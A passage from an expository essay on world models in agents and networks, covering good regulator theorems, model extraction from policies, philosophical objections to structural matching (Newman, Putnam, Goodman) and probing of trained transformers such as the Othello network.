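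Wonham and later collaborators extended the principle to systems with any kind of state. In their version the environment runs by itself, and the controller has a fixed policy, so the coupled system runs by itself too. Let w be a pair of an environment state and an internal state, F(w) the next pair, and m(w) the internal state in w. Let K be the set of pairs in which the controller is on target, and K₀ the set of pairs that can occur once the system has settled. The theorem assumes that K₀ contains exactly one pair for each state of the environment. It also has three named conditions:

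- Regulation: K₀ lies inside K, and F never leads out of K₀.
- Feedback: if two pairs in K have the same internal state, the pairs that follow them also have the same internal state. The idea is that a controller on target receives no error signal, so it runs by itself.
- Observability: any two different pairs in K₀ have different internal states, either now or at some later time.

The copy of the environment follows quickly.

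1. By the feedback condition, there is a function α such that α(m(w)) = m(F(w)) for every w in K. This is the equation for a homomorphism.
2. By the regulation condition, a settled system stays in K₀, so the equation continues to hold.
3. If two pairs in K₀ had the same internal state, they would also have the same internal state at every later time. By observability, they must be the same pair.

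The settled controller's internal states therefore correspond one to one with the environment's states and change in step with them. For example, a telescope that keeps a star exactly centred receives no error signal, so its motor has to turn the mount in time with the Earth. If we divide the Earth's rotation into 360 steps, the motor needs at least 360 states, which have to follow one another as the Earth's positions do.

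The conclusion is an isomorphism, but the assumptions nearly state it already. Baltieri and colleagues restate the theorem with each assumption separate, and they find the assumption of one settled pair per environment state hard to motivate. This assumption means that the environment's state determines the controller's state, which already gives a map from environment states to controller states. The feedback condition then makes this map a homomorphism. Without the assumption of one pair per state, the controller still models the settled system as a whole, including itself, but only through the map that keeps the controller's state and discards everything else. In this sense, any part of a system that runs by itself, such as a clock in the same room, is a model of the whole.

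Baltieri and colleagues also point out that many control strategies violate the feedback condition. For example, if wind shakes the telescope and astronomers tolerate a small error, the mount must keep correcting itself while it is on target. The observability condition excludes the regulator that always closes the shutters, unless we first merge all kinds of weather into one. More generally, the copy leaves out any difference in the environment that never affects the controller.

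The controller's copy is also of limited use for planning. The environment in this theorem runs by itself, so the copy contains nothing about the effects of different actions.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Baltieri and colleagues proved that we can also interpret a controller with this kind of model as having beliefs about its environment, although its sensors don't affect those beliefs. In the paper by Virgo and colleagues, the same four researchers then proved a theorem that needs far fewer assumptions.

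In the model used by Virgo and colleagues, an agent with internal state ι takes an action π(ι). The environment changes and returns a reading y, and the agent moves to the internal state φ(ι, y). The goal is a set G of acceptable pairs (x, ι), where x is the state of the environment, so it can concern the environment, as for a thermostat, or the agent itself, as for an animal regulating its body temperature. They call the agent a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the coupled system never leaves once inside. This means little more than that the agent succeeds from some starting points.

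The observer can now attribute a belief to each internal state:

B(ι) = the set of all x such that (x, ι) is in R.

In state ι, the agent "believes" that the environment is in one of the states in B(ι). For this to make sense, the agent must update its beliefs reasonably. After it takes the action π(ι) and receives the reading y, its next belief, B(φ(ι, y)), must include every state the environment could now be in, given that it was previously in one of the states in B(ι). The next belief may also include other states, because the agent is allowed to forget information.

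Virgo and colleagues prove that the beliefs meet this condition exactly when the system never leaves R. If the system never leaves R and x is in B(ι), then (x, ι) and the next pair are both in R, so the next environment state is in the next belief. Conversely, if the beliefs always include the new state, no step can lead out of R. Because R lies inside G, in every state the agent believes that its goal is satisfied.

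For example, suppose the robot in the corridor carries a lamp that should be lit only at the green place. The robot always moves left, and the lamp is on only when the reading after a move is green. Let R pair the unlit lamp with all four places and the lit lamp with place 1 only. The robot then believes it could be anywhere when the lamp is off, and believes it is at place 1 when the lamp is on. After the robot moves left and sees white, a careful reasoner would conclude that it is at place 2 or 3. The robot's belief still includes all four places because its lamp is off, but it doesn't need the more precise belief to control the lamp correctly.

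This notion of a model also covers agents that seem to have none. Virgo and colleagues use the example of a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so its belief never changes, however complicated the room is. A robot that has to avoid the green place can always move right and needs no memory. If it starts at place 2, 3 or 4, we can interpret it as always believing it is at one of them. By contrast, a detective who eliminates suspects one at a time has beliefs that change with the evidence.

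The observer has a lot of freedom in interpreting the agent. For the robot that always moves right, R could also contain only places 3 and 4, or only place 4, and the robot would then have a different belief. The theorem also applies to any other environment in which the agent would succeed, so an observer could interpret the agent as having beliefs about one it has never been in. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, which raises the question of whether it is a real model.

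The set R resembles a bisimulation, because each related pair leads to another. But a bisimulation must have this property for every action, while R needs it only for the actions that the agent's policy chooses. States related by R also don't have to agree on any reading, as long as the pair is acceptable. This match is much weaker than bisimilarity, which is why it holds for every good regulator. The proof covers only deterministic systems, and Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend it to random ones.

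### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues start from a more demanding kind of success, in which the agent has to achieve many different goals, some requiring long sequences of steps. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities p(x′ | x, u). The agent can get from any state to any other and sees the state at every step.

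A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as getting to place 2, moving left there and arriving at place 1 in the next step. A goal can also offer alternatives, so that completing any one of several sequences is enough. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The theorem is that the agent's policy then determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

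|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The estimate comes from giving the agent a series of choices. In the slippery corridor, for example, a move left from place 2 succeeds nine times in ten. The agent has to attempt this move ten times, returning to place 2 after each attempt. Its first action must signal whether it is aiming for at most r successes or for more than r. An optimal agent picks whichever is more probable.

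| r | Probability of at most r successes | Probability of more than r | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | More than r |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | More than r |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | At most r |

Someone who knows nothing about the corridor can infer from the switch at r = 9 that a move succeeds with probability between 0.84 and 0.93. More attempts give a narrower range. If the agent isn't optimal, it may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

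For this move, the general bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 if an optimal agent can manage goals of depth 19. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a depth of 1,801. The bound approaches zero as the depth grows, even if the agent's failure rate is high, as long as that rate stays fixed. But the bound is weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001 and an optimal agent can manage a depth of 21, the error could be about 0.01, so the agent's model might give the transition a probability of zero.

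Richens and colleagues also prove that long goals are essential. If an agent is optimal only at goals that it must achieve in the next step, its choices give no information about the transition probabilities, because it has to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

A simplified version of the method was tested on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents always failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Even so, the extracted model's average error was low. It fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agents still had a low average failure rate.

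*General agents contain world models* proves a theorem about the agent's policy, which is a function from histories and goals to actions, although the title suggests that the model is somewhere inside the agent. If the agent were an enormous table with an entry for every combination of history and goal, the same questions would produce the same estimates, although no part of the table need resemble the corridor. Richens and colleagues say that they prove a model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning. The extracted model also gets its states from the person asking the questions, who has to describe the goals in terms of the environment's states. The theorem therefore shows that the agent has the information needed for an approximate copy of the environment, but not that its internal states form one.

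### Agents that cannot see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what happens if the agent can't see the state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends their theorem to such agents and to agents that choose their actions at random. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because otherwise an agent could toss a coin for every choice and reveal nothing.

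Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. In the slippery corridor, an optimal agent chooses to aim for 21 successful moves in a row over a single slip, because 0.9²¹ is about 0.109 and the probability of a slip is 0.1. It chooses a single slip over 22 successful moves in a row. These two choices alone show that the probability that a move succeeds is between 0.897 and 0.901.

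The result for hidden states is surprising at first, because it holds even if every place in the corridor is white. To choose its first action correctly, the robot has to know how often moves succeed. After that, it can move at random, because the goals have no time limit and it will eventually make the required moves as often as necessary, though it may achieve its goal without ever noticing.

This works only because the goals refer to places the robot can't see. Cifuentes points out that if they referred to its readings instead, a robot in an all-white corridor could be optimal without knowing anything. It is an open question which transitions we could recover in general from such goals. The theory of bisimulation at least sets a limit. If two environments give the same probabilities for all readings under all courses of action, an agent that is optimal in one is optimal in the other, so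 its choices can't reveal which one it is in.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) asks what a capable agent has to remember. The agent bets on tests like those in predictive state representations, such as moving left twice and seeing green. Suppose a test would succeed with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another. If both histories lead to the same memory state, the agent must bet the same way after both, and its chance of winning is on average at least 44% below the best possible. An agent that bets well must therefore have different memory states after the two histories.

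With enough tests, the memory must make the distinctions between predictive classes, or at least the large ones. This result therefore comes closer than the one about policies to showing that internal states match the environment's, though it does not require the memory to reflect the hidden states. Nayebi also assumes only that the agent does well on average, and stresses that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tasks never test.

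In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees its state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. Suppose a robot can read the number of its place but can't tell whether it is in the corridor or the ring. At place 4, the quickest way to the green place is left in the corridor and right in the ring. A robot that does nearly as well as possible in both environments must have different memories in each by the time it chooses a direction at place 4. The closer it is to optimal, the less its possible memories in the two environments can overlap.

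Yamin and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, a decoder can read the approximate transition probabilities from the agent's memory. One condition is that the values of goals designed to test single transitions can already be predicted from the memory, so it is not surprising that the memory contains the transitions. The result about different memories doesn't need this condition, but it requires the robot to distinguish environments only where they call for different actions.

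### How much competence is realistic

The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes one failure rate for all goals up to some depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a deterministic agent ignores its history and isn't optimal, no failure rate below 100% can hold at every depth. Small weaknesses can add up over long goals. If an agent's chance of success at one sub-goal is 1% below the best possible, its chance of achieving it 100 times in a row is 63% below the best possible. We therefore can't take an ordinary agent, keep its failure rate fixed and increase the depth until the model is as accurate as we like.

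They suggest testing an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. If the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, with δ below one half, on goals that depend only on a particular transition, the error for that transition is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

This gives 0.025 instead of 0.1 for an optimal agent, a depth of 19 and the move in the slippery corridor. An agent can then have an accurate model of the few steps that matter for a task and be wrong about the rest. The estimate depends only on the agent's choices, but Lu and colleagues certify it by comparing it with the true probability, so someone who doesn't know the environment can't complete the test.

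We can also extract a model from an agent's estimates of long-run reward. The Bellman equation relates the value of an action to the probabilities of the next states and their values. If we know these values for enough different goals, we can solve the equations for the probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tests this idea on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, with agents that learned only four goals and never trained an explicit model. Among agents with neural networks of different sizes, those with higher rewards almost always had more accurate extracted models. The rank correlation between reward and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Policies trained in the more accurate models also did better on goals that the original agents had never practised.

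## Whether a structural match is enough to call something a model

Suppose that an agent's memory is isomorphic to its environment. It is tempting to conclude that the memory is a model of the environment, by an argument with two premises:

1. The agent's internal states and the moves between them match those of the environment.
2. If the states and moves of one system match those of another, the first system is a model of the second.

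Theorems like those of Weinstein and colleagues can establish the first premise. The second is a claim about what a model is, so it needs a different kind of support. Critics have objected that matches are too easy to find, that matching is symmetric while modelling is not, that a perfect match can never be mistaken, and that an agent can use structure without representing anything.

### Any structure on any collection

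Bertrand Russell argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that we would then know almost nothing about it.

Newman's definition of "same structure" is isomorphism for relations. Two collections have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners are. In Newman's example, the first collection is a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and join two dots with a line whenever the two people know each other, the dots have the same structure as the people.

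We can also work in reverse, starting from the drawing and giving its structure to any collection with as many members as there are dots. We pair each member with a different dot, in any way, and call two members "related" when a line joins their dots. So if we know only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains. Demopoulos and Friedman, in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*, conclude that on Russell's view everything else we could know about the unperceived world would follow from logic.

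By the same method, four stones on a beach have the structure of the corridor. We number them from 1 to 4 and define "left" and "right" on the numbers as in the corridor. If we instead define the moves as in the ring, the same stones have the structure of the ring.

Newman considered whether we could exclude artificial relations, which are just lists of pairs. Suppose such a list relates *a* to α, β and γ, and contains no other pairs. Once the four things have these names, exactly the same pairs stand in a genuine relation, that of having names from different alphabets. A similar trick works for any structure. Counting only important relations doesn't help either, because we can't judge a relation's importance if all we know is which things it relates. Newman concluded that we must know something about the relation itself, for example that it holds between events that are causally next to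 each other.

For an agent's memory, we can meet this demand by comparing the moves the memory actually makes, which is also how we closed the loophole that Higgins and colleagues found in one-to-one labellings. The stones, by contrast, stay where they are whatever the robot does.

### The rock that runs every program

Even when physics fixes the moves, we still have to decide what counts as a state. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam used this freedom to argue that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If having a mind were just a matter of implementing the right automaton, a rock would then have one. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument for automata without inputs:

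1. A rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because outside influences such as light and gravity keep changing it.
2. Divide the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven minutes. Let s₁ be the set of all physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the set for the second minute, and so on. These sets don't overlap.
3. Take an automaton that alternates between A and B. Let A correspond to "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B to "s₂, s₄ or s₆".
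4. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton does.

We can match the rock's states to the robot's places in the same way. If the robot starts at place 4 and goes left once a minute, it is at places 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in turn. If we match s₁ to place 4, s₂ to place 3, s₃ to place 2 and the remaining sets to place 1, the rock's state corresponds to the robot's place throughout.

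Chalmers replies that the match must also hold for runs that could have happened but didn't. If the rock were in any state that corresponds to A, it would have to move to a state that corresponds to B. But a passing lorry could have shaken the rock into a state that corresponds to no state of the automaton. The automaton may also have states that it never entered during those seven minutes, and Putnam's construction gives them no physical counterparts. The rock reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states on one run.

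This reply needs strengthening, as Chalmers shows by giving the system a clock and a dial. The clock reliably ticks through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, Chalmers assigns the clock's states to a run of the automaton. If that run misses a state, he starts a new run from it with the dial at 2, and so on until no states remain. Every state of the automaton then has a counterpart, and every tick leads to the right successor, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers accepts this result and blames the automata, which are too simple to describe a mind. Each of their states has only one successor, so the states can only form lines that end in loops.

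Adding inputs changes this. In the corridor, place 2 leads to place 1 under "left" and to place 3 under "right". A clock ticks the same way whatever the robot does, so no state of the clock can have both successors. Chalmers therefore requires the right successor for every state and every input, including inputs that never occur. This is the equation for a homomorphism from the physical system onto the automaton, but it must also hold as a law and not by coincidence.

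The stronger condition excludes the rock, but it admits any system with the right outputs that has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs. Each record is a different physical state, so we can assign it to whichever state of the automaton those inputs lead to. Suppose one machine always outputs zero, while another tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a record of its inputs and a dial, the first machine implements the second. The log of actions qualifies as a copy of the corridor for the same reason.

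Chalmers deals with such cases by dividing the automaton's state into parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must interact correctly in every combination. A fake could then succeed only if every region recorded the previous contents of all the others. With three regions, the records would triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long, and no realistic system could store them. Chalmers still thinks a complete definition should exclude such a system in principle, but leaves open how to do so.

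*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a finite time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through in one run. Whether a trace could be enough for a mind is a separate dispute, but it isn't enough for a model that an agent uses to choose its actions. A robot that compares going left with going right has to work out the result of both, although it will take only one.

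### Decoders that can find anything

Researchers can test what a neural network would do in other circumstances by changing its internal state and watching the output. In causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if its internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changing a state and changing the corresponding variable have matching effects.

Suppose a network has to decide whether the equations x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄ have the same truth value. An algorithm could check each equation separately and then compare the results. To test whether the network does this, we run it on one input, replace the part of its internal state that supposedly stores the first result with the same part from a run on another input, and see whether the answer changes as the algorithm's would.

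The stored result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply a reversible function, the alignment map, which is usually linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible function is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable.
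- Different inputs always lead to different internal states in every layer.
- Every layer has internal states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables.

Under the second assumption, the internal state plays the same role as the input record in Chalmers's example, because it still identifies the whole input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute what the algorithm would answer after a replacement, and then output an internal state that makes the network give that answer.

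The experiments went further than the theorem, because the researchers found matches in networks that cannot solve the task. On the two equations, a non-linear map reached over 80% accuracy with an untrained network. The researchers also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a task about two people, such as Juana and Kristi. The text says that Kristi gives something away, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. Non-linear maps matched untrained models of every size perfectly to an algorithm for choosing the name. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map was nearly perfect throughout training. The score of a linear map, by contrast, rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

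This favours linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify the preference formally. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be, and some networks seem to store information non-linearly. Testing a map on new cases helps to some extent. The non-linear map did badly on test sentences with names that weren't in its training data, but a map that captured how the network tracks people should work whatever their names are.

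### Conditions for a world model in a network

Li and colleagues build a restriction on decoders into their definition of a world model. Let w be the state of the world and α(w) the data that a network receives about it. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into an internal state, and the second part, f₂, turns the internal state into an output. Let M(w) be a simplified state of the world, and let d be a decoder. The definition requires that

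d(f₁(α(w))) = M(w) for every state w.

We can draw this as a rectangle with the world at the bottom left. One route goes up to the data, along the top to the internal state, and down through the decoder to the simplified state. The other goes straight along the bottom, and both must give the same simplified state. For a robot vacuum cleaner, w could be everything about the living room, α(w) a camera image, and M(w) the robot's position on a floor plan.

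If we could choose d and M freely, we could always satisfy the equation, as in Newman's construction, by taking any decoder and defining M(w) as whatever the upper route gives. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to be simple, by a standard that researchers fix beforehand. The decoder might have to be linear or read only one neuron. If the world is too messy for a formula, M might be a judgement that people can make quickly, such as whether a reviewer liked a product.

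Even a simple decoder may find something uninteresting, so three further conditions address this. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function recovers the same simplified state directly from the data. For example, suppose a network receives a record of two moves around the ring from place 1. Two moves in the same direction lead to place 3, and two in opposite directions lead back to place 1. No linear function of the two moves separates these cases. If a linear decoder can nevertheless read the final place from the internal state, the network has computed something that the decoder could not have computed from the moves alone.

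The structure found inside a network may already be present in its data. Suppose the world is a smooth dynamical system whose state consists of n numbers. A network sees only one number at each step and is trained to predict the next, and researchers then find a smooth copy of the full system inside it. By a theorem of Floris Takens, under mild conditions any 2n + 1 successive observations already contain such a copy, so the network could contain it simply by passing on its input. For a pendulum, whose state consists of its angle and its speed, five successive readings are enough.

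Text can contain structure in the same way. Counting how often words occur near each other gives a rough linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country. If a linear decoder finds geography inside a language model, we still have to check that the same geography was not equally easy to find in the text.

Comparing a decoder for the data with one for the internal state can be unfair if the data and the state differ greatly in how many numbers they contain, because more numbers give a linear function more freedom. Li and colleagues suggest replacing the first part of the network with a random function and trying to recover the same simplified state from its output. The non-linear maps that worked on untrained language models would fail this control.

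A world model is "emergent" if no function as simple as the one that recovers it from the network's internal state can recover it from the output. For example, we would expect a network trained to output a robot's location to represent that location internally, so that representation would not count as emergent. "Emergent" here does not mean that the model appears suddenly during training.

The remaining condition is that the model be "causal", because a network might contain a perfect map and never use it. In the strongest version, the simplified state determines the output completely, so that some function c satisfies

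c(d(z)) = f₂(z) for every internal state z.

Li and colleagues expect this only in artificial tasks. The weaker version requires the model to determine only one varying aspect of the output. In 2017, researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activity varied with the reviewer's mood. Although this neuron cannot determine the next character, fixing it at zero made the network write negative reviews, and fixing it at one made it write positive ones.

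Li and colleagues expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which satisfy the equation only in some contexts. The equation also need only hold approximately, since a network may combine a world model with unreliable rules of thumb.

These conditions exclude most trivial matches, but we still have to judge which functions count as simple. A linear decoder will miss a map that the network stores in a more complicated form. For an agent, we could also require the decoder to be a homomorphism, which would test whether the internal states change correctly as well as whether we can read them.

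### Which of the two is the model

If a robot's memory is isomorphic to a corridor, the corridor is also isomorphic to the memory, but nobody would call the corridor a model of the memory. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument in *Languages of Art* (1968) against the view that pictures represent things by resembling them. A duke resembles his portrait as much as it resembles him, but he doesn't represent it. Two cars from the same assembly line resemble each other more closely than any portrait resembles its sitter, yet neither is a picture of the other. Likewise, two robots that have copies of the same corridor in memory do not have models of each other.

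Bisimulation doesn't determine which of two systems is a model of the other, since reversing the pairs of a bisimulation gives another bisimulation. A homomorphism does have a direction, but that direction depends only on which system makes more distinctions.

Theories of structural representation appeal to use to explain which of two matching structures represents the other. For example, a robot's memory would represent a corridor, rather than the reverse, because the robot uses the memory to get around the corridor. Chris Swoyer (1991) emphasised that we reason about a map or an equation to reach conclusions about what it stands for. Robert Cummins and Nicholas Shea have developed related theories of mental representation. On such views, a structural match makes something a representation only if a system exploits the match.

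In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) explain exploitation in terms of cause and effect. A system exploits a match if improving the match would make the system more successful at its task and damaging it would make the system less successful. Their example is the rat's hippocampus, where the tendency of certain cells to be active together mirrors the distances between places. Distorting this pattern in a rat that has already learned a maze should make the rat worse at finding food there, and greater distortion should have a larger effect.

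Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the rat's map determines what the rat does, but whether the rat succeeds also depends on how well the map matches the maze. This is their answer to the objection that the match explains nothing because the map alone causes the rat's behaviour. The same change to the map could help in one maze and harm in another, so to predict its effect on success, we have to know whether it brings the map closer to the maze the rat is in. They add that a closer match helps only up to a point, because very detailed maps take a lot of resources to build and use.

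A system's internal states can match the structure of its environment without the system using that match. A thermostat, for example, contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms up, so similar shapes correspond to similar temperatures. But the thermostat doesn't rely on these similarities. If we rearranged the shapes so that the one for 33° was more like the one for 17° than like the one for 34°, it would work just as well, provided that each shape still switched the heating correctly.

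The same distinction applies in the corridor if every place has a different colour. One robot stores the last colour it saw and looks up what to do. Another has an internal copy of the corridor that it updates as it moves. Each robot has a different internal state for each place. If we cover their sensors, the first robot's memory stops changing, but the second can still keep track of its place and try out a route in memory before taking it. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski regard this kind of internal control as typical of structural representations. Cells in a rat's map, for example, can fire in sequence while the rat sleeps or plans a route.

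In *Understanding Structural Representations*, Artiga (2026) doubts that exploitation picks out a single important kind of representation. A cell in a cricket's ear fires much faster when a bat's ultrasound is present. If we doubled the ratio between the fast and slow rates, the cricket would escape just as often, so it does not exploit the relation between the two rates. Part of the visual cortex is laid out like the visual field, but perhaps only because short connections save energy. In that case, moving the cells while keeping their connections would change nothing that matters to the animal.

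However, a bee that learns to associate yellow with nectar passes the test. The association is useful because it corresponds to a real connection in the world. If a child paints the flowers pink, nearby bees will learn to look for pink and will do badly once the paint is gone. Few people would call a simple association a map. Artiga considers stricter conditions, such as requiring some component to respond to the relation between the internal states, or to perform mathematical operations on those states. But these additions may explain the system's abilities better than the general idea of exploiting structure does.

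### Room for error

Two systems are either isomorphic or not, so if a model had to be isomorphic to what it models, no model could be wrong. The faulty model of the lock described earlier has all 11 states but swaps the two buttons in state 9. We would normally say that it models this lock but contains one mistake. Under the isomorphism requirement, it would count only as a perfect model of a different lock, one whose buttons are swapped in that state.

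Cummins avoided this by separating what a representation matches from its target, which is what a system applies it to. If someone uses a map of Paris to find their way around Berlin, the map still matches Paris, and the mistake is the mismatch between the map and its target, Berlin. The faulty lock model is about this lock because someone uses it to open this lock. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski likewise treat similarity as a matter of degree and judge success by the task of the larger mechanism. On their view, a rat with a distorted map has a poor map of its own maze, even if the map fits another maze perfectly.

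How an agent uses its internal states can also determine which place each state corresponds to. In the unmarked ring, a robot whose copy is one place off is still right under a different pairing of states with places. But suppose the robot has to deliver a parcel to place 1 and always drops it when its memory is in a particular state. That state then corresponds to place 1, and if the robot drops the parcel at place 2, its memory was wrong. The error shows up only in the failed delivery, not in the robot's moves or readings.

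This account requires us to say what a system's task is. For a robot, we can usually ask its designer. For an animal, many philosophers look to what the mechanism has contributed to survival, and for a trained network, they look to what training rewarded. Neither approach always picks out a single target.

### Useful structure without content

Enactivists explain cognition through an organism's activity in its environment and deny that cognition generally requires internal representations. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that a structure can correspond to something and help an organism act without having content, that is, without being true or false of anything. A tree's rings, for example, correspond to its age but aren't true or false of it. Hutto and Myin accept that people have thoughts with content, but think that much of what animals and people do doesn't require them.

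Weinstein and colleagues side with the enactivists when they discuss their own theorem. They consider the reply that elaborate representations could make an organism's activity more efficient, but answer that such representations might be unnecessary and that an internal structure similar to the environment does not automatically represent it. In their theorems, this structure arises even though the system never aims to produce it. They also hold that the link between a symbol and its meaning is arbitrary, as the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure said of words. If so, no amount of structure could determine what a symbol means. They nevertheless call the result an "internal model" in their abstract, so they seem to use the phrase without implying that the model has content.

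The origin of a structure doesn't settle whether it is a representation, because a robot can exploit a structure that arose by accident. The theorem of Weinstein and colleagues doesn't establish whether the robot uses its copy of the corridor. If the robot uses the copy to plan a route, damaging the copy will make its plans worse, so the copy passes the test for exploitation. The copy fails the test if the robot's choices never depend on it, however perfect the match is.

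Hutto and Myin could accept all of this and still deny that the copy has content. The remaining disagreement is over whether failing because of a mismatch counts as being mistaken. I think such a failure is enough to call the copy a model, since people usually use that word to explain why an agent succeeds in one environment and fails in another. It is much less clear that it is enough to call the copy a belief.

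### Isomorphism and bisimulation under the objections

The two criteria have different weaknesses. Newman's argument implies that isomorphism constrains only the number of states if the moves and readings are unknown. Bisimulation ignores that number, but it ties the states to readings the agent receives, so we can compare more than bare structure. Without readings, though, bisimulation is the weaker criterion. We can pair every state of one deterministic system with every state of another that has the same actions, so the unmarked ring and the unmarked corridor are bisimilar, although they are not isomorphic.

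Isomorphism also excludes the records that caused trouble for Chalmers, such as the log of actions, while bisimulation accepts them. But if we may merge the log's entries before comparing, as Putnam merged the states of the rock, isomorphism no longer excludes the log.

Neither criterion determines which system is a model of the other, but bisimulation can detect one kind of error that isomorphism cannot. Suppose one place in the ring is green and the rest are white, and a robot's memory contains an exact copy of the ring but puts the robot one place away from its actual position. The memory and the ring are isomorphic, including their color readings. But the robot's current internal state is not bisimilar to its current place, because some sequence of moves will lead to green in one and white in the other. The robot therefore has the right map but is wrong about where it is. If the map itself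 is wrong, the bisimulation distance can measure how much the differences matter for rewards.

Enactivists have more reason to object to isomorphism as a condition for successful action. It would require a robot in the ring of eight places to make distinctions that never affect what it sees. Bisimulation doesn't require these distinctions, but it still requires a match in every reading, so a robot that only carries parcels would have to track a film playing on the wall.

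## What has been found inside trained networks

Researchers can read every number inside a trained neural network, change any of them and run the network again, so they can test directly whether its internal states match a world and whether its outputs depend on that match. In most of these experiments, the network learns to predict the next move or symbol in a sequence without receiving the state of the world that produces the sequence.

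### Decoding, updating and editing

Let x(p) be the state of the world after a sequence of moves p, and z(p) the network's internal state after it has read p. Researchers train a decoder d on some sequences and can then apply three tests to others:

- Decoding: the decoder gives the true state, so d(z(p)) = x(p).
- Updating: the decoded state moves as the world does. If a move u takes the network from z to z′, then d(z′) = f(d(z), u).
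- Editing: if researchers change z so that the decoder reports a different state, the network's output becomes what would be right for that state.

A decoder that never fails the first test also passes the second, as long as nobody interferes with the network. Writing pu for the sequence p followed by u,

d(z(pu)) = x(pu) = f(x(p), u) = f(d(z(p)), u).

Even if each state can be decoded from the network, the network may be working it out afresh from the whole sequence of moves rather than from the previous state. To tell the difference, researchers have to put the network into a state by hand, give it further moves and see whether the decoded state continues from there.

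The updating test is the equation for a homomorphism from internal states to world states. An isomorphism would also require the decoder d to be one-to-one. Real networks can't be expected to meet this requirement, because their internal states vary with many things besides the state of the world. At best, a network is isomorphic to its world after we merge all internal states that decode to the same world state.

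A bisimulation also requires the outputs to match. We can pair each internal state z with its decoded state d(z) and treat the network's predictions, such as which moves are legal, as its outputs. The pairing is a bisimulation if these predictions are always correct for the decoded state and the updating test holds. The editing test gives evidence about whether the network uses the match, and it can also produce internal states that never occur in normal operation.

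### The internal state of a transformer

A recurrent network has an obvious internal state, a fixed-length list of numbers that it recomputes from the previous list and the latest input. A transformer has no list that it updates this way. At each position in the sequence, each layer computes a list of numbers, called the activation, from the activations one layer below at that position and all earlier ones. The activation at one position is therefore not a function of the activation at the previous position and the latest input. Later positions do not use the top layer's activations at all.

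The full stored context, meaning the activations in every layer at every position so far, does have an update rule. Each move adds new activations and leaves the old ones unchanged. As long as different moves leave different activations, the context records the whole history, so it matches any deterministic world as trivially as the robot's log of actions does, even if the network is untrained. Rosas and colleagues prove that the full history always works as a world model, even in random environments. They compare it to Funes, a Borges character who cannot forget anything.

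A match with the stored context is therefore informative only if the decoder is restricted, for example to a linear function of the activation at the latest position. If such a decoder gives the same answer after two different routes to the same state, the network has already merged the two histories with respect to the property being decoded.

### Othello

In the best-known experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-tile board, and every move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, which then change colour. The network received only the names of the tiles played. After training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because another network,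 trained without games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02%.

The researchers then trained decoders to say whether each tile was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear decoder, lowest error in any layer | Nonlinear decoder, lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
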